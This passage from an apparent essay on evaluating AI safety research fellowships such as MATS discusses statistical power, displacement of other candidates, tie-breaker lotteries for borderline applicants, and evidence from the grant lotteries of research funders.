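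The auditor replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the programme may change more for people near the cutoff. Even if it does change their careers more, most of the benefit can still come from the strongest fellows. Suppose an outstanding fellow will do work worth 100 units, and the programme adds 5 per cent by getting them started sooner. A marginal fellow's career is worth 6 units, and the programme raises their chance of having it by 50 percentage points. The programme then adds 5 units through the outstanding fellow and, on average, 3 through the marginal one.

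A better reply is that selectors may not know who the best three will be. In the reassessment of 60 junior researchers, the two strongest performers had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". ML4Good, however, has found that nobody in the bottom tenth of those it admitted ended up in the top tenth. But in a cohort of 15, each of those tenths is one or two people. Even if ratings predicted nothing, the lowest-rated participant would perform best in only one cohort in 15, so about half the time it wouldn't happen in any of ten cohorts.

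Even if some applicants near the cutoff are exceptional, a pooled study won't measure the programme's effect on them. Suppose one near miss in 100 founds an important research organisation, and the fellowship doubles that chance. With 174 people per side, the expected number of founders is 1.7 among the near misses and 3.5 among the fellows, and chance could easily reverse that order. The study can inform a decision about whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, as the auditor suggested. Deciding whether the whole programme should exist also requires a judgment about its best fellows, and case histories are probably the only evidence on them.

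### Jobs, rivals and employers

A study of applicants counts a job as a gain even if another candidate lost it. The auditor cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, in a field that is mainly short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If most junior posts attract several good candidates, much of a programme's effect on careers will be displacement. For example, if a fellowship raises the chance of getting a job by 15 percentage points, and four in five of those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, it adds 3 people to the field for every 100 fellows near the acceptance cutoff.

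The auditor proposes asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who else was in the final group and what the managers would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. This is quick, and answers given during a search are better than answers recalled years later. Managers may overrate the person they chose, so it would help to ask them to rate the runner-up before they know who has accepted.

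Displacement can also make a programme look less useful than it is. Selective fellowships screen applicants, so an employer who trusts the selection can spend less time searching, even if every fellow would have found a job anyway. A comparison of fellows with near misses doesn't measure this benefit because it goes to employers. The auditor agreed that this was a real service and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost to find the same person themselves.

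### Late results and false negatives

Kidd says that MATS's most valuable results, such as new organisations and senior appointments, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme, which he considers a long wait when AI may transform the world within a few years. The auditor's design partly avoids this wait by studying past applicants, since those from 2024 already have careers to examine. But MATS has actual offer data only for its two latest rounds. For the summer 2026 round, an 18-month follow-up would finish around the end of 2027.

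A small study may also do harm if readers take "no significant effect" to mean that a programme doesn't work. With 50 people on each side, the minimum detectable effect is 28 points. A fellowship that added 10 points would usually produce a non-significant result, and a funder might then close it.

Researchers can guard against this by stating beforehand the smallest effect that would justify the programme. Suppose a place costs $50,000 and a funder would pay $500,000 for one more person in the field. The programme breaks even at an effect of 10 percentage points. Researchers can then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect that large, and call the programme ineffective only if the data do. With 174 people per side, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 10.5 points either way, so an estimate of 4 points would not settle whether the effect reaches 10 points.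 The funder would still learn that an effect of 20 points is unlikely, which may be enough to change how much it gives.

### A lottery for borderline applicants

A lottery would avoid the multiplier. A programme could admit its best applicants, reject its weakest, and draw lots among the rest. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. Researchers have used it to study college aid in Nebraska, where the top students all received money and only the middle group entered the draw.

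Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculate how much a partial lottery helps. If Δ is the share of applicants in the draw, half of all applicants get places and ranks are evenly spread, then compared with a pure cutoff, the precision of the study improves by a factor of

1 + 3Δ² × (2 − Δ²)

The table applies this to a 15-point effect.

| Share of applicants in the draw | Gain in precision | People needed per group |
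|---|---|---|
| None (pure cutoff) | 1 | 700 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 560 |
| 35% | 1.7 | 410 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 300 |
| All | 4 | 174 |

Small lotteries therefore help less than one might hope. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) describes an earlier comparison of draws covering 20, 35 and 50 per cent of subjects, in which the required sample size also fell as the draw grew. These figures still assume straight-line relationships. A study that analyses only the people in the draw avoids that assumption but needs 174 winners and 174 losers.

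Readers of the audit suggested that MATS randomise admission among its best applicants for one round. Kidd gave three main reasons against it. First, he thinks every cohort matters because there may be only a few years before AI reaches human level, and slightly worse fellows would waste the time of the field's best mentors. Second, the mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them work with someone they don't want. Third, the results would take too long. He also expected little benefit from the results, beyond a better comparison between fellowships and other ways of spending money on AI safety.

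That comparison could be very useful, since the auditor estimates that at least $70 million has gone into these programmes. The objection about mentors is serious, but it doesn't rule out every lottery. Each mentor could name two people they would be equally happy to take as their last fellow, and MATS could toss a coin to choose between them. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 more people than received offers, so many mentors presumably had a second choice in mind. A mentor who sees a clear difference between the two could decline to take part.

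The small number of applicants is a bigger problem for the proposal than Kidd's objections. If a coin toss chose between two applicants in each of the 25 MATS streams that ranked at least five people, one round would yield 25 pairs and could detect only effects of 40 points or more. Reaching 174 pairs would take seven rounds, or more than two years at three rounds a year, plus 18 months of follow-up. Randomising offers among all 189 ranked applicants could detect an effect of 22 points in one round, but it would override the mentors' first choices, which Kidd wants to avoid. A lottery would therefore also have to be pooled across programmes.

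A random draw at the earlier gate would let mentors choose among the people who got through. It would avoid the cutoff multiplier, but it would still need about 5,800 people per side because so few people near that gate become fellows.

Some readers also thought it unfair to reject a strong applicant by chance. One suggested telling applicants about the draw in advance and giving the losers a certificate saying they had qualified. The certificate would help the study as well, because both groups would hold much the same credential and any difference in their outcomes would mostly reflect the training, mentoring and money.

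### What funders' lotteries have shown

Several research funders already draw lots among applications that reviewers have judged good enough. New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major one, in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of the council's applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39), and the ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). Judging by these intervals, the trial would probably have detected an increase in publications only if it was about two thirds or more, far above the 20 per cent that Jacob and Lefgren estimated for NIH fellowships. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive but an important proof of concept, according to HERC, Oxford's health economics centre.

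An Austrian lottery provides more evidence on what gets funded. FWF's 1000 Ideas programme gives €50,000 to €175,000 for risky projects, and the consultancy Technopolis evaluated it between September 2025 and January 2026. The evaluator Anete Vingre writes in *Funding high-risk research* that the draw weakened the link between applicants' earlier citations and their chance of funding. Citations to the resulting work also varied more than under ordinary FWF grants. This comparison doesn't isolate the lottery's effect, because FWF also seeks out unusual ideas for the programme and reviews them anonymously. About a quarter of the funded researchers said their projects did not meet their original aims. FWF plans to keep the programme separate from its other grants, and partial randomisation remains an option.

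Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German foundation's 2024 competition for teaching projects, which held a draw before reviewing proposals. Of the 5,792 eligible people who sent a short summary, 500 were drawn to submit a full proposal, and 152 received money. They estimated that the cost of working time was 68 per cent lower than if everyone had submitted a full proposal for review. For a fellowship, an early draw could save mentors a lot of reading. But it would be an inefficient way to measure the effect of a place, because most winners of the draw would still be rejected, as they were in the German competition. Even with 5,792 people, comparing winners and losers of the draw could detect the grant's effect on a yes-or-no outcome only if that effect were at least 22 percentage points.

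The Volkswagen Foundation's lottery protects the experts' choices. The foundation says its jury first picked the best 15 to 20 proposals, and it then ran a lottery among all the eligible ones. A fellowship with enough money and mentors could copy this by letting mentors fill their usual places and drawing lots for a few extra ones.

Applicants have been fairly tolerant of lotteries. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, a survey of New Zealand applicants, 25 per cent thought randomisation was inappropriate for these grants, and winners viewed it more favourably than losers did. Among the German applicants, 49.6 per cent preferred the early lottery and 47.8 per cent preferred conventional review. These views are about project grants, and people may feel differently about a lottery that could decide whether they enter a field.

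The largest test of outcomes is still under way at the British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the United Kingdom and began awarding grants of up to £10,000 by lottery in 2022. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70 per cent and that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, also found a rise of about 500 applicants a year, using the academy's other schemes as a comparison. A fellowship that announced a lottery might likewise attract different people, and its results would then describe them better than its earlier applicants.

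In its 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If about 60 per cent passed the quality threshold, as in earlier rounds, some 480 eligible applicants lost the draw. One round of that size could detect an effect of 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome, about half the smallest effect detectable by comparing MATS's offers with its waitlist. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because applicants and award holders had become more diverse. It also needs more time to measure what the research produced, since the grants last up to two years and the trial was originally planned to last three.
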